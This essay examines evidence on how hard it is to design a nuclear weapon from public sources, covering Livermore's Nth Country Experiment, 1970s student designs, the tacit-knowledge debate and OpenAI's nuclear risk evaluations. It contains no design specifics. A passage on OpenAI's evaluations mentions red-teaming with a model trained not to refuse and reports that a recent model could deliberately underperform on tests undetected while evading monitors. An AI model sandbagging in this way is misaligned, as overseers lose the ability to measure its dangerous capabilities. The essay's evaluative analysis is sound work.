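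Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, takes the phrase to mean about a dozen kilotons, roughly the scale of the Hiroshima bomb. He points out in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012) that a terrorist might be satisfied with much less. A design could therefore fail as a weapon for a state and still be extremely dangerous. Livermore was studying states, so its verdict does not directly establish whether terrorists could succeed.

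"Credible" is more ambiguous. It might mean that the device would probably explode with a useful yield, or that the designers had good reason to trust their prediction of that yield. A design can meet only the first standard if it works but its makers were wrong about how well. The designers claimed something close to the second when they called their final design "credible without a test". A government planning to rely on a few untested weapons would need that kind of confidence.

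Two Livermore physicists, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, wrote the critique. They put the design through the laboratory's usual sequence of calculations, using computer codes that the team had not been allowed to use. A footnote explains that one part of their analysis dealt with an earlier version of the final design. Most of what they concluded is still secret, but a few sentences survive:

- The laboratory's detailed calculations "disagree with both of these numbers". The numbers themselves are missing, and so is any explanation of what they measured.
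- The critics could not reconstruct the team's predictions from the data in its report.
- The designers had correctly noted that they had little firm information on one important property of their design. The result was so sensitive to something that "confidence in the expected yield is unwarranted".
- Another point, now deleted, also called for caution about the yield.

Eby and Germain also thought that the designers had followed their own tastes in places. The designers liked one early decision partly because it led to a more interesting problem, but a government might want the quickest result. Another decision rested on a judgment about the national economy that nobody would ask weapons scientists to make. This criticism concerns the experiment's realism rather than its physics, and it suggests that the experiment may have overstated the time a determined country would need for a simpler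 goal.

Wellerstein concluded from the surviving sentences that the designers' confidence was probably unjustified, and he found nothing in the summary report to suggest that anyone else expected the design to work as they had predicted. He thought that using the experiment as evidence that weapons are easy to design was "unwarranted, if not actually misleading". In his view, the hard part of design is knowing that a weapon will perform as expected, which the established powers learned from many test explosions. He suspected that three new physics PhDs lacked the range of skills for the problem they had chosen, although more experienced people with some engineering and chemistry might have managed it.

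The critique is strong evidence against the team's claim to have a reliable prediction, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the device would have exploded. Two sets of calculations can disagree about a design that works, and the public text does not show how large the disagreement was or whether the team's figures were too high or too low.

### The verdict

In the preface to the summary report, Frank wrote that he would state the experiment's conclusions in two sentences, but reviewers deleted both. For years, the main public evidence of success was a conversation that Dobson described to journalists in 2003. Dobson recalled that after the last briefing at Livermore, Frank told him and Selden that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Wellerstein objected that the comparison means little unless one knows what units Frank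 had in mind. The account is also one person's memory of an informal remark made more than thirty years earlier.

The memory is hard to reconcile with the documents. According to the National Security Archive, the designers did not find out whether the bomb could work until after that last briefing, in 1968. But Frank wrote in his summary report that they had already received the results of the hypothetical test, and Dobson said in the briefings that the committee had then asked the designers what they had learned from those results. Perhaps the committee gave them measurements without saying how good the design was, or Dobson may have misremembered the order of events. The results are redacted, so the discrepancy cannot be resolved from the public record.

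In January 2025 the Archive released documents with better evidence, which Wellerstein did not have in 2012. In the introduction to the briefings, Frank told officials that two facts about the experiment were unclassified: the team had used only unclassified sources, and it had succeeded. A State Department notice for one briefing announced that three young physicists had achieved "a workable nuclear weapons design". The 1969 report includes a question about whether the laboratory was surprised at the "successful outcome".

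People other than the designers did regard the experiment as a success, and at least one of them had seen the classified critique. This weakens Wellerstein's argument that there was no evidence of success, though not his point that the public can check little. But Frank had helped run the experiment and was hardly an independent judge, and the State Department official was arranging a talk and may have repeated what Livermore said. Neither document explains which meaning of "credible" the design satisfied.

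The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), written before the newer documents came out, calls the result undetermined. Those documents show that Livermore reached a firmer conclusion, but whether that conclusion was right is still undetermined.

### Briefings to an audience that could not react

After the paper test, Dobson and Selden spent months presenting their work to officials. They tried out the briefing at Livermore and the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the military, then took it to the Atomic Energy Commission, the CIA, the State Department, Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, and others. They also visited Los Alamos and Sandia, the other main weapons laboratories. They delivered the briefing in the style of the *Huntley-Brinkley Report*, a television news programme with two presenters. Over time they cut much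 of the physics and said more about how they had reached their decisions.

Everyone in the audience needed a clearance for weapons information, but the presenters were still not allowed to learn any official secrets. Livermore wanted to question them later about what people could work out from public sources, so Frank asked listeners not to reveal or imply anything classified in their questions. Some listeners could have graded the design on the spot, but they had to hide their opinion from its designers.

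They may not have hidden it completely. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Dobson and Selden inferred that they had succeeded from the reactions at their briefings, where civilian officials looked stunned and weapons scientists did not look surprised. The organisers had insisted on written communication during the design work to prevent such signals. The reactions at the briefings came too late to affect the design, but they could affect what the designers believed about it, and that belief later shaped the press accounts.

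Frank's summary gives the experiment's formal end as 10 April 1967, the day of the paper test. The later report gives September 1968, when Livermore staff met the designers and finally asked them leading questions with "no holds barred". The staff then showed them what US weapons scientists knew and took them to see the laboratory's test site. After that the designers could no longer serve as outsiders, so repeating the experiment would have required new people. Selden joined Livermore's weapon design group and later became chief scientist of the US Air Force, while Dobson left to teach physics.

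In March 1969 Selden wrote an epilogue that compared the experiment with what he had learned after almost half a year of real weapons work. It might be the most useful assessment, because he had done both kinds of work, but reviewers removed nearly all of it.

### What is still secret

The Energy Department first released part of the summary report in 1995, after a request from the National Security Archive. Reviewers withheld the list of publications the team had read, the technical appendices, most of the account of the design, and the specific conclusions on whether it was practical. The 1969 report was even more heavily redacted. It originally listed nearly a hundred questions from the briefings, but the public version omits many of the questions along with the answers.

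The Archive accepts that information on weapon design deserves special protection, but it has appealed, arguing that reviewers may have withheld facts from the 1969 report that the department had already released in the earlier one. In Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Just Declassified Cold War-Era Docs About DIY Nukes*, Wellerstein called the near-complete redaction "rather silly", since the point of the experiment was that heavy secrecy would not stop even a country with three physicists.

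Livermore probably could not have published a full result safely, because the evidence outsiders would need to check its verdict is much the same as the evidence that would help someone build a weapon. If the team succeeded, its reading list is a revealing selection of public material, and officials may classify such selections. Readers could also learn from the official critique where the design was weak.

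### How far the result goes

Even if Livermore's verdict was correct, the experiment produced one success from one attempt. That result is compatible with almost any success rate, since a standard 95% confidence interval runs from 2.5% to 100%. The three physicists count as one trial because they worked as a team, shared ideas and depended on the same committee.

A single success was good evidence on Livermore's original question, because one convincing example is enough to show that something is possible. The average success rate also matters less to a government, which can choose its best people, run several teams and try again after a failure. The experiment is much weaker evidence about what a typical physicist could do, and weaker still about someone without a physics degree.

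Livermore also had no comparison group. To measure how much secrecy slowed the designers down, it would have needed a similar team with access to classified documents, working for the same time under the same rules. The closest comparison comes from the laboratory's own history. Dennis points out in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that Livermore's first two weapon tests failed even though its designers had all the written knowledge of Los Alamos. The comparison is loose because they were trying unusual designs, but it shows that experts with the secrets could produce a plausible design that failed when built.

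The Nth Country team never faced that test, because nobody built the device and the rules had removed the problems of making its parts and obtaining its material. The designers wrote that submitting a finished design was in some ways harder than preparing for a real test, because during construction they could have learned from problems and made changes. But construction would also have exposed mistakes that a paper exercise does not reveal.

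For anyone measuring uplift from AI, the experiment resembles a control group without a treatment group. It shows that the baseline for capable physicists was already well above zero in the 1960s. People new to the subject, working mostly part-time, produced a design that weapons scientists considered worth analysing with their best codes and that Livermore officially called a success. If physicists with a chatbot produced a similar paper design today, that alone would not show that the chatbot had helped.

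The result also limits which tests could detect uplift. If a team of good physicists can already produce a credible design without AI, testing only whether they produce one can't show that a model helped. Evaluators would have to test whether a model makes the work faster or more reliable, or lets people with less training succeed. The experiment gives only a rough reference for speed, because its three person-years include report writing and exclude support staff time. It gives no public figure for reliability and no information about less skilled people.

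The baseline for people of the same ability has probably risen since then. They have easier access to a larger literature, and Wellerstein notes that any modern desktop computer far outperforms the machines Livermore used for the team's calculations. But they would not have a committee of weapons designers to answer their letters. Without access to the correspondence, nobody outside the government can say how much the 1967 design depended on those answers.

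## Student bomb designs and the dispute over what a paper design proves

The Livermore physicists worked in secret, and professional weapons designers graded them. In the 1970s, three American undergraduates attempted much the same task in public, without a laboratory's help or an agreed way to judge the result. Newspapers treated their designs as proof that almost anyone could make an atomic bomb. People who had designed real weapons were more cautious, and two sociologists later argued that a paper design covers only part of the work.

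The idea behind the best-known student designs came from Theodore Taylor, who had designed nuclear weapons at Los Alamos. In John McPhee's book *The Curve of Binding Energy* (1974), Taylor argued that the important secrets had been public for years, and that the only real barrier to a crude weapon was obtaining the nuclear material. He wanted governments to guard that material better, so students who set out to prove him right had a political reason to succeed. A student who tried and failed would probably not have made the news, so nobody knows how many attempts there were besides the three famous ones.

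### The NOVA student

NOVA's documentary *The Plutonium Connection*, broadcast on 9 March 1975, asked how likely terrorists were to steal plutonium and make a bomb from it. To find out how hard it would be to design a bomb, the producers at the Boston public broadcaster WGBH commissioned an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to attempt a design from unclassified information. Most accounts say the student took about five weeks.

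The producers needed an expert on nuclear weapons to judge the design on television. Secrecy rules kept American weapons designers from commenting, so the producers asked Jan Prawitz, a Swedish defence scientist, who reportedly thought the design had a fair chance of exploding.

Choosing a foreign judge avoided the American rules but left some doubt about what the judge knew. Sweden had studied building a bomb until the 1960s but never tested one, so Prawitz had no Swedish weapon to compare the design with. "A fair chance of exploding" is also a weaker standard than Livermore's, because a design could meet it without having a useful or reliable yield.

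Later descriptions exaggerated the result. The University of Utah's library lists the film as Angier's *Plutonium Connection* (1975), after its producer and writer, and says that a 20-year-old managed to make an atomic bomb from "materials which are readily available". The student had only produced a design, and Taylor's point was that the most important material was not readily available.

### John Aristotle Phillips at Princeton

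John Aristotle Phillips, a physics student who had transferred to Princeton in 1975, set himself the task of designing a bomb. He reasoned that if a student as unpromising as himself could do it, almost any intelligent person could. He handed in the paper in May 1976, so it took him at most one academic year. Lange's *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, a column for Princeton's alumni magazine, describes the paper as work for a seminar on arms control. Other accounts call it an independent research project for his physics degree.

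The physicist Freeman Dyson, who taught the seminar with Harold Feiveson, agreed to supervise the paper but told Phillips he would give him no classified information. Phillips worked from declassified books and reports and his own calculations. He also got some of what he needed by phoning companies, so he did not show what a person could do with a library alone.

Dyson gave the paper an A. The grade became the centre of the story, and readers took it to mean that the bomb would work. Dyson rejected that reading in his memoir *Disturbing the Universe*. Phillips had learned the relevant physics quickly and well, he wrote, but the design was "far too sketchy" for anyone to ask sensibly whether it would explode. The part that impressed and frightened Dyson was the first, in which Phillips described how he had collected his information.

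So Phillips's famous grade was for research. Because Dyson had promised to reveal no secrets, he could have corrected mistakes in textbook physics but could not have pointed out a mistake that only classified knowledge would expose. A single letter grade for the whole paper suited that position because it revealed almost nothing about any particular part.

At least one other physicist, Frank Chilton, was apparently more positive. Xataka On's *A Princeton Student Wrote a Paper in 1977 on How to Build* reports that he considered the design feasible. But the article gives the wrong year for the student's paper and claims that the FBI confiscated it, so it is weak support for a technical verdict. Lange says people on campus argued for months about whether the design would work.

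### What officials did with the Princeton paper

Dyson took the paper out of circulation himself, and neither the FBI nor any other part of the government confiscated it. In February 1977, after newspapers had picked up the story, someone from the Pakistani embassy tried to buy the design, and Phillips reported the approach to the FBI. Senator William Proxmire then used the incident to embarrass France, which was preparing to sell nuclear technology to Pakistan.

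In Time magazine's version, Pakistani agents tried to kidnap Phillips, and the government had to classify his paper because the public sources he had combined amounted to a top-secret document. The kidnapping seems to be an embellishment of the attempted purchase. The classification claim is harder to dismiss, because the born secret doctrine might cover a good enough design even if its author used only public facts. But that legal possibility does not show that anyone reviewed this paper and classified it.

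Accounts also differ on how the story got out. Lange writes that Dyson and Phillips went to the press together, because the conclusion that there were no secrets left would have no effect without publicity. In the other version, a classmate told a local reporter, and Taylor, who was then at Princeton, advised Phillips that speaking publicly might help stop the French sale. Many newspapers missed Phillips's argument that there was no secret left to find, and reported that a student had discovered it. Some implied that he had built a bomb.

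### Dmitri Rotow's design

Dmitri Rotow, who later found the wrongly declassified weapons report at Los Alamos during the *Progressive* case, presented his own design to a Senate subcommittee in 1978. It is the least known of the three designs. Senators could draw conclusions about policy from his presentation, but the hearing could not serve as a technical review because few members of a subcommittee could judge the physics, and an expert with the classified knowledge to do so could not safely use it in an open session.

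*ABC's of Bombs*, a 1979 Harvard Crimson editorial defending *The Progressive*, mentions a Harvard student, probably Rotow, who had managed only a B- in a physics course. It says that the student and two other undergraduates had independently designed "workable A-bombs", and that the government "simply classified" the designs. It does not say who had found them workable, or when and how officials had classified them. One sentence in a polemical editorial is weak evidence of what happened to the papers, but better evidence of what people believed by 1979, when the three designs had become a standard argument against nuclear secrecy.

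Those details did not affect the main conclusion of the Harvard Crimson editorial, that governments had to control the nuclear material because they could not control the knowledge. Taylor had argued the same, and the argument does not depend on whether any of the students' bombs would have exploded.

### What the three designs measured

The student designs extended the evidence from the Nth Country Experiment to people with much less training. For that experiment, Livermore had chosen physicists from the top quarter of American PhDs. Phillips and the Harvard student were undergraduates with unimpressive marks, although students at Princeton, Harvard and MIT do not represent the general public.

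The student designs were also graded less rigorously. Livermore's graders ran the design through the laboratory's own computer codes, and none of the students is known to have had a comparable review. The two kinds of evidence are hard to combine because the most capable participants had the best graders, while the weaker participants had graders who either lacked the classified answers or could not use them openly.

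Even the claim that the students used only public sources is imprecise, because for a few years some public documents contained information that should have stayed secret. GAO's *Erroneous Declassification of Nuclear Weapons Information* (1979), an audit for Congress, reported that officials had rushed nearly 1.5 million documents through declassification between 1971 and 1976 and had released some very sensitive information by mistake. There is no evidence that the students used any of it, but the baseline for what a diligent library user could learn may have been higher than the government intended.

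### Two expert assessments

In *Nuclear Proliferation and Safeguards* (1977), the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, concluded that a small group with the nuclear material could possibly design and build a crude explosive without ever having seen classified literature. This conclusion went further than the student papers because it covered building as well as design. It was also more guarded than the headlines, since the office did not claim that most groups would succeed.

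Ten years later Taylor returned to the subject in *Can Terrorists Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1987), written with J. Carson Mark, a former head of the theoretical division at Los Alamos, and three colleagues. They agreed that people with no weapons experience could make a crude device, but only under demanding conditions, and they thought the work would need a team of specialists. They noted that rough drawings of early weapons were easy to find, but that the detailed drawings a builder would need were not, and that producing them would take a great deal of skilled work.

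The difference between a rough drawing and a complete design explains much of the confusion about the student designs. Dyson said Phillips's design was too sketchy to assess, so it belongs with the rough drawings. A student could do everything the newspapers reported and still have most of the design work left before building anything.

The 1987 assessment is probably the best public judgment on the question because former weapons designers wrote it. They could publish their conclusions and general reasons, but not the classified experience that would show whether their conditions were too strict or too lenient, so readers have to take much of the assessment on trust.

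### The argument from tacit knowledge

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the world would lose much of what it takes to make nuclear weapons, even if every textbook survived. Anyone who wanted the weapons back, they argued, would have to repeat something like the original invention. They were writing about disarmament and responding to the common belief that nobody can uninvent the bomb.

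The argument depends on a distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes definitions of both. Explicit knowledge is information that people can put into words or symbols and then store and copy. Tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", so documents cannot pass it on effectively. If weapons work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, a paper design tests only part of the task, because it consists entirely of explicit knowledge.

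Mackenzie and Spinardi drew some of their evidence from interviews. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of the research, they report that designers at Los Alamos and Livermore were emphatic that their computer programs had not replaced human judgment. They estimated that the United States had no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers. Dennis, drawing partly on the same research, writes that the laboratories needed about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer. Designers were often happy when a test came within 25% of their prediction.

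A lone student also lacks the colleagues who supply some of this judgment. The National Security Archive describes design work at the laboratories as communal and hierarchical, with senior people reviewing each proposal. The Nth Country physicists complained about working without this.

Interviews like these may overstate how much expertise bomb design requires. Experts in any trade tend to think that outsiders underestimate it, and weapons designers in the 1990s had a particular reason to stress that nobody could replace them, because the Cold War was over and their numbers were shrinking. They were also describing the design of advanced weapons for a large arsenal, which may need far more judgment than designing a crude device.

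The historical evidence is independent of the designers' opinion of themselves. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American bomb. Soviet scientists set out to copy it, with Stalin's full support, and still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain had sent scientists to work on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, and its own attempt to copy the bomb also took longer than that project. Dennis adds that Pakistan reportedly received a weapon design from China in the early 1980s, apparently with little effect on how quickly it developed its own.

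These countries had something close to the secret answers and still faced years of work. But their experience does not show how much the answers helped, because nobody knows how long each country would have taken without them. The Soviet figure also includes, as Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, the enormous job of producing plutonium in a country that the war had devastated, so we cannot tell how much of the delay came from missing skill.

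### The first programmes had no teachers

A strong reply to the argument that weapon design depends on tacit knowledge is that the first atomic bomb was made without any. Nobody had designed a nuclear weapon before, so no tacit knowledge of how to do it existed, yet the people who made the bomb succeeded in a few years. Several other countries have since succeeded with little or no personal training from experienced designers. If newcomers can do without inherited skill, its absence cannot be much of a barrier.

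Dennis accepts that the first designers had no tacit knowledge of bombs, but writes that they had a great deal of tacit knowledge from neighbouring fields, such as experimental physics and chemistry. Many American physicists of the time had learned practical electronics as boys by building radios. The designers acquired the missing skills during the project, at great expense. The physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy, but the laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

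On this view, newcomers can develop the skill without inheriting it, but this takes time, people and repeated failures. Dennis therefore claims only that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on. He does not think it will stop a determined state.

The answer is convincing for states that want dependable weapons, but less so for a group that would settle for one crude device, because the history comes almost entirely from national programmes with higher ambitions. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that their evidence does not rule out that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude device reasonably quickly, and they thought the South African programme had to some extent done so.

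With that concession, their view is fairly close to that of Mark and Taylor's group, who also thought a crude device was possible but beyond a lone amateur with a rough drawing. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reports that Wellerstein likewise stresses the technical gap between designing a weapon on paper and building one. The remaining dispute is over how wide that gap is for the crudest device that would still be dangerous, and anyone who knows from experience learned it inside a weapons programme.

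### Tacit knowledge and AI models

People who assess AI models have taken up the tacit knowledge argument, mainly in biology, where Anthropic gave it as one reason to interpret its written planning trial cautiously. The best evidence so far comes from the two larger biology trials. AI clearly helped novices with on-screen tasks in one, but did not measurably help them at the laboratory bench in the other. This is what we would expect if models convey explicit knowledge well and practical skill badly. But the trials used different tasks and participants, and the laboratory trial could have missed a real benefit.

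Nobody can run the laboratory half of that comparison for nuclear weapons, because volunteers would have to build a weapon. Evaluators who want to discount a model's performance on paper have to rely on the historical record, all of which predates language models.

That history may be a poor guide, because tacit knowledge is defined to include knowledge that nobody has yet written down, as well as knowledge that nobody can. Readers can't put follow-up questions about the unwritten details to a document, but they can put them to a chatbot, which might answer as Livermore's committee answered the designers' letters. Skills that can't be written down can also become less important. Dennis gives the example of a standard method for copying DNA, which at first worked only for a few gifted technicians and is now done by a machine that any laboratory can buy. An evaluator who allows for tacit knowledge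 would need to know which skills a weapon still requires and whether a model could teach them, but the people who know this best are again not allowed to discuss it.

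## OpenAI's tests built from unclassified information

Between December 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI published the results of testing three of its models for nuclear and radiological risk. It used only unclassified information, so the tests could measure little beyond how well a model knew the open literature. By contrast, the people who graded the Nth Country design at Livermore knew the classified physics. In April 2025, OpenAI moved this risk out of the group it tests most strictly, partly because nobody can study it fully outside a classified setting.

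OpenAI ran the tests under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its models. At the time, the framework had four risk levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk was Medium or lower after safety training and other protections.

### Nine experts and 42 conversations

The most open-ended test appears in the system card for o1, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI (2024) recruited nine specialists in nuclear and radiological topics through a senior member of its national security team and screened them for experience in industry and government. The specialists learned the definitions of the four risk levels and took a 20-question quiz on them. They then held free-form conversations with a version of o1 that OpenAI had not trained to refuse, to find out whether it could help with steps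 in developing a weapon.

The experts produced 42 conversations. The final ratings were Low for 32 and Medium for 10. Four initially received a High rating, but additional experts reviewed them and lowered all four ratings. OpenAI does not give the reasons for the changes.

According to OpenAI's description, only ratings of High or above received a second review. This could catch an expert overrating a wrong answer, but not an expert giving a Low rating to a correct and important one. When the correct answers are classified, experts may well miss important answers more often than they overrate wrong ones. OpenAI also doesn't say whether any of the nine experts had ever held a clearance, which would have given them a reason to avoid High ratings. As is usual in red-teaming, there was no control group.

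OpenAI then gave the same risky prompts to the version of o1 it planned to release. That version refused every prompt from the Medium and High conversations, and OpenAI rated the model Low for nuclear and radiological risk. The final rating therefore reflects the released model's refusals, while the ten Medium conversations are better evidence of its knowledge. A user who got around the refusals would have had the Medium version. When OpenAI revised its framework four months later, it called re-running ability tests on a model with its safeguards in place a "flawed approach" to checking those safeguards.

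### Two sets of multiple-choice questions

OpenAI also used two sets of multiple-choice questions written by Jake Hecla, a nuclear security fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with a doctorate in nuclear engineering. The first set has 222 questions on general nuclear engineering, emphasizing subjects that matter for preventing the spread of weapons. The second has 87 harder questions, which require expert and tacit knowledge, connections between fields, and calculations. OpenAI describes the material in the second set as unclassified but potentially sensitive.

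"Tacit" must be meant loosely here, since nobody can put truly tacit knowledge into a multiple-choice question. The harder set presumably tests facts that experienced people tend to know and newcomers do not, which is useful but still explicit knowledge.

OpenAI asked o1 each question 32 times and graded the consensus answer. The model scored 70% on the harder set and beat GPT-4o, an older model, by 20 percentage points on the general set. Deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, scored highest, with 74% on the harder set (OpenAI, *Deep Research System Card*, 2025) and 77% on the general set (OpenAI, GPT-4.5 system card, 2025). GPT-4.5, a large general-purpose model without o1's extended reasoning, scored 9 percentage points higher than GPT-4o on the harder set.

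The questions were never online, so deep research could not have found Hecla's answer key by searching the web. When OpenAI tested the model on published hacking challenges, its success rate on the professional ones was 29.6%, but this fell to 17.7% once OpenAI removed the attempts in which it had found hints or solutions online. Deep research could still look up the facts behind Hecla's questions. A person with a search engine and enough time might have found the same facts, so some of the model's score may reflect the baseline rather than uplift.

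OpenAI reports no human scores for either set, so readers cannot tell how much of either score was uplift. A score of 74% on the nuclear questions might be well above or well below what a typical nuclear engineer would get. OpenAI did collect human scores in biology, where it gave one set of laboratory questions to 19 scientists with doctorates. Their median score was 42%, and deep research scored 28%.

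The o1 results suggest that the harder questions were not close to dangerous. The safety-trained version of o1 had refused all the experts' risky prompts, but it scored about as well on these questions as the version without refusals. By contrast, the released version of GPT-4.5 scored zero on a set of long-form questions about biological weapons because it refused to answer them. The format may explain part of the difference, since a model reveals very little by picking one of several options. But OpenAI's safety training evidently did not cover most of the harder questions given to o1.

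### How much 87 questions can show

With only 87 questions, chance can shift a model's score by several points. If the questions are a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, and a model answers a proportion *p* of them correctly, the standard error is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/87. The standard error measures how much the score would vary from one sample to another. For a score of 74%, it is about 4.7 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 9 points (1.96 × 4.7). The model's score on the whole pool could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 83%.

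A comparison between two models is even less certain, because chance affects both scores. If two models answered separate samples of 87 questions and both scored near 65%, the standard error of the gap would be the square root of 2 × 0.65 × 0.35/87, or about 7.2 points, and the 95% margin of error would be about 14 points. GPT-4.5's 9-point gain over GPT-4o falls inside that margin, although OpenAI called it a "significant improvement".

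OpenAI may still have been right, because both models answered the same questions and a comparison question by question can be much tighter. A gap of 9 points is about eight questions. There are many ways to get there:

- If GPT-4.5 answered eight questions correctly that GPT-4o got wrong, and lost none, the improvement is hard to put down to luck. Two equally good models would produce such a one-sided result less than once in a hundred tries.
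- If GPT-4.5 gained 20 questions and lost 12, the net gain is the same, but two equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in five.

OpenAI published only the totals, so readers cannot tell which case is closer to the truth.

By the same arithmetic, the margin for a gap between two models on the 222 general questions is at most about 9 points, so o1's 20-point lead over GPT-4o was real. Deep research's 3-point lead over o1 on that set could easily be chance. On the harder set, deep research led o1 by 4 points, or three or four questions.

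OpenAI calculated its own 95% intervals in the February cards differently. It resampled the model's attempts at each question and treated the questions as fixed, so the intervals show how much a model's score would change if it took the same test again. OpenAI warned that this method can understate the uncertainty for very small question sets because it ignores the variation between questions. Judging how well a model understands the subject requires the wider margin.

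Even the wider margin understates the uncertainty, because Hecla chose the questions rather than drawing them at random. If one author favours areas that the public literature covers well, every model will score too high, and more questions from the same author will not correct this. OpenAI names no second author or reviewer for either set. A second specialist, writing independently, would probably have improved the test more than another hundred questions from the first.

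The single score also doesn't show how performance differs between subjects. OpenAI says the 87 questions cover nine topics, although it lists ten, across both nuclear and radiological weapons. A model could be strong on radiological questions and weak on nuclear ones, or the reverse, and get the same 74%. Scoring each topic separately would be imprecise, because with fewer than ten questions per topic on average, each score would have a margin of error of roughly 30 points.

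### High scores and low scores

OpenAI said in all three system cards that it had not used or accessed any classified information or Restricted Data for the tests. It said this limited its ability to assess "certain steps in the weapons development process", and that a comprehensive evaluation would require collaboration with the Department of Energy. With the information it had, the company believed that none of the three models could meaningfully help someone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon, though for o1 it made this claim only about the version with safeguards.

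OpenAI reported less evidence for that conclusion as its models improved. For deep research and GPT-4.5, it reported results from the two question sets but no expert conversations. It also gave more weight to physical obstacles, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. These obstacles are a reason to think the overall risk is low, but they do not help measure what a model knows.

The multiple-choice scores cannot show how much a model would add to weapons work, because a test with public answers leaves out the secret steps. Suppose a task has ten steps and open sources explain seven of them. A test writer without access to secrets can write questions only about those seven. A model that knows nothing about the other three could score 100%, and so could a model able to work them out. The scores would not distinguish between these two models, which is what an evaluator most needs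 to do.

An answer key built from public information can also be wrong. If the open literature contains a mistake that people with clearances are not allowed to correct, a model that repeats the mistake will score higher on that question than a more capable model that works out the right answer. Hecla's sets may contain few such questions or none, but neither Hecla nor OpenAI could have checked without access to classified information.

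A model with a high score could save a user time searching public sources, which took a good part of the Nth Country physicists' effort. It might also help people with less training than those physicists understand what they read. But OpenAI's nuclear tests had no human participants, so they could not measure that kind of uplift.

Low scores are easier to interpret than high ones. A model that fails on public material is unlikely to be much help with harder steps that build on it, so a low score is some evidence of low risk even if the grader knows no secrets. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) states more generally that some tests can help rule out a dangerous ability, but a good score on them does not prove that the model has it.

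Even so, a low score is reassuring only if the model was giving its best answers. OpenAI treats its results as lower bounds because better prompting, more attempts or extra tools might reveal more ability. Refusals can also hide knowledge. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 63% on a private set of 60 multiple-choice biology questions, but 90% if every refusal counted as correct. The true figure is probably in between. OpenAI also found that Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected when the company pushed it to evade its monitors. A low score from a recent model therefore needs more checking than one from a 2024 model.

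By February 2025 this problem hardly arose for the nuclear questions, because the best model answered about three-quarters of them correctly. A test that can only rule out danger is of little use once models do well on it. OpenAI also had not published a pass mark, so it is unclear what score would have changed its conclusion.

### Open benchmarks

Some evaluators publish their questions and answers, so anyone can run the test and dispute the marking, which outsiders cannot do with Hecla's questions. NuclearQAv2, which came out in June 2026, is an open benchmark for nuclear subjects.

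An open benchmark is even further from the secret steps than a private test, because it can include only what is safe to publish. A rising score is evidence of general competence in nuclear science and engineering, which is also useful for running reactors. The score does not measure weapons uplift, because the test leaves out whatever separates a good nuclear engineer from a weapons designer and does not compare people with and without the model.

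Publishing a test also makes its scores less reliable over time, because a model may have seen the answers in training or may look them up during the test. For this reason, OpenAI classed the published benchmarks in its deep research tests as contaminated. One of them was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, a set of 3,668 questions on hazardous knowledge. It covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity but, despite its name, has no nuclear section.

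### The framework change of April 2025

On 15 April 2025, less than two months after the GPT-4.5 tests, OpenAI published version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*. The framework separates Tracked Categories, which the company measures for each major release, from Research Categories, where it is still working out what to measure. Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement became the Tracked Categories. Nuclear and radiological risk, which OpenAI had previously assessed alongside chemical and biological risk, became a Research Category.

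To be tracked, a risk must meet five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable way for advanced AI to cause the harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** people could not already cause the harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in 2021.
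- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** the harm is immediate, or nobody could feasibly prevent it once it has begun.

OpenAI does not say which of these nuclear risk fails to meet, but its explanation points mainly to the second. It argues that basic information about weapon design is public, but that the information and expertise needed for a working weapon are extensive and classified. There are also physical barriers, such as access to materials and specialised equipment. OpenAI concludes that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context".

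One could also argue that the physical barriers make the risk less plausible, or that the risk is not net new because trained physicists produced a weapon design from public sources in the 1960s. OpenAI makes neither argument explicitly. It almost certainly did not doubt that a nuclear weapon would cause severe harm.

The change affects what OpenAI must do before releasing a model. For a Tracked Category, OpenAI sets thresholds in advance and must have adequate safeguards before releasing a model that reaches the High threshold. A Research Category has no fixed threshold and no automatic bar to release. For these categories, OpenAI promises to develop its understanding of the threat, invest in better tests, and share summaries of its findings "where feasible". The framework's "potential response" to a model that gives meaningful help with these weapons is to strengthen safeguards in consultation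 with the US government. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse dangerous questions about weapons and tests whether they do.

The secrecy that makes nuclear help hard to measure has therefore also led to looser rules for it. This seems backwards, because uncertainty about a severe risk is usually a reason for more caution. OpenAI took roughly that approach elsewhere. It says in the 2026 governance framework that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

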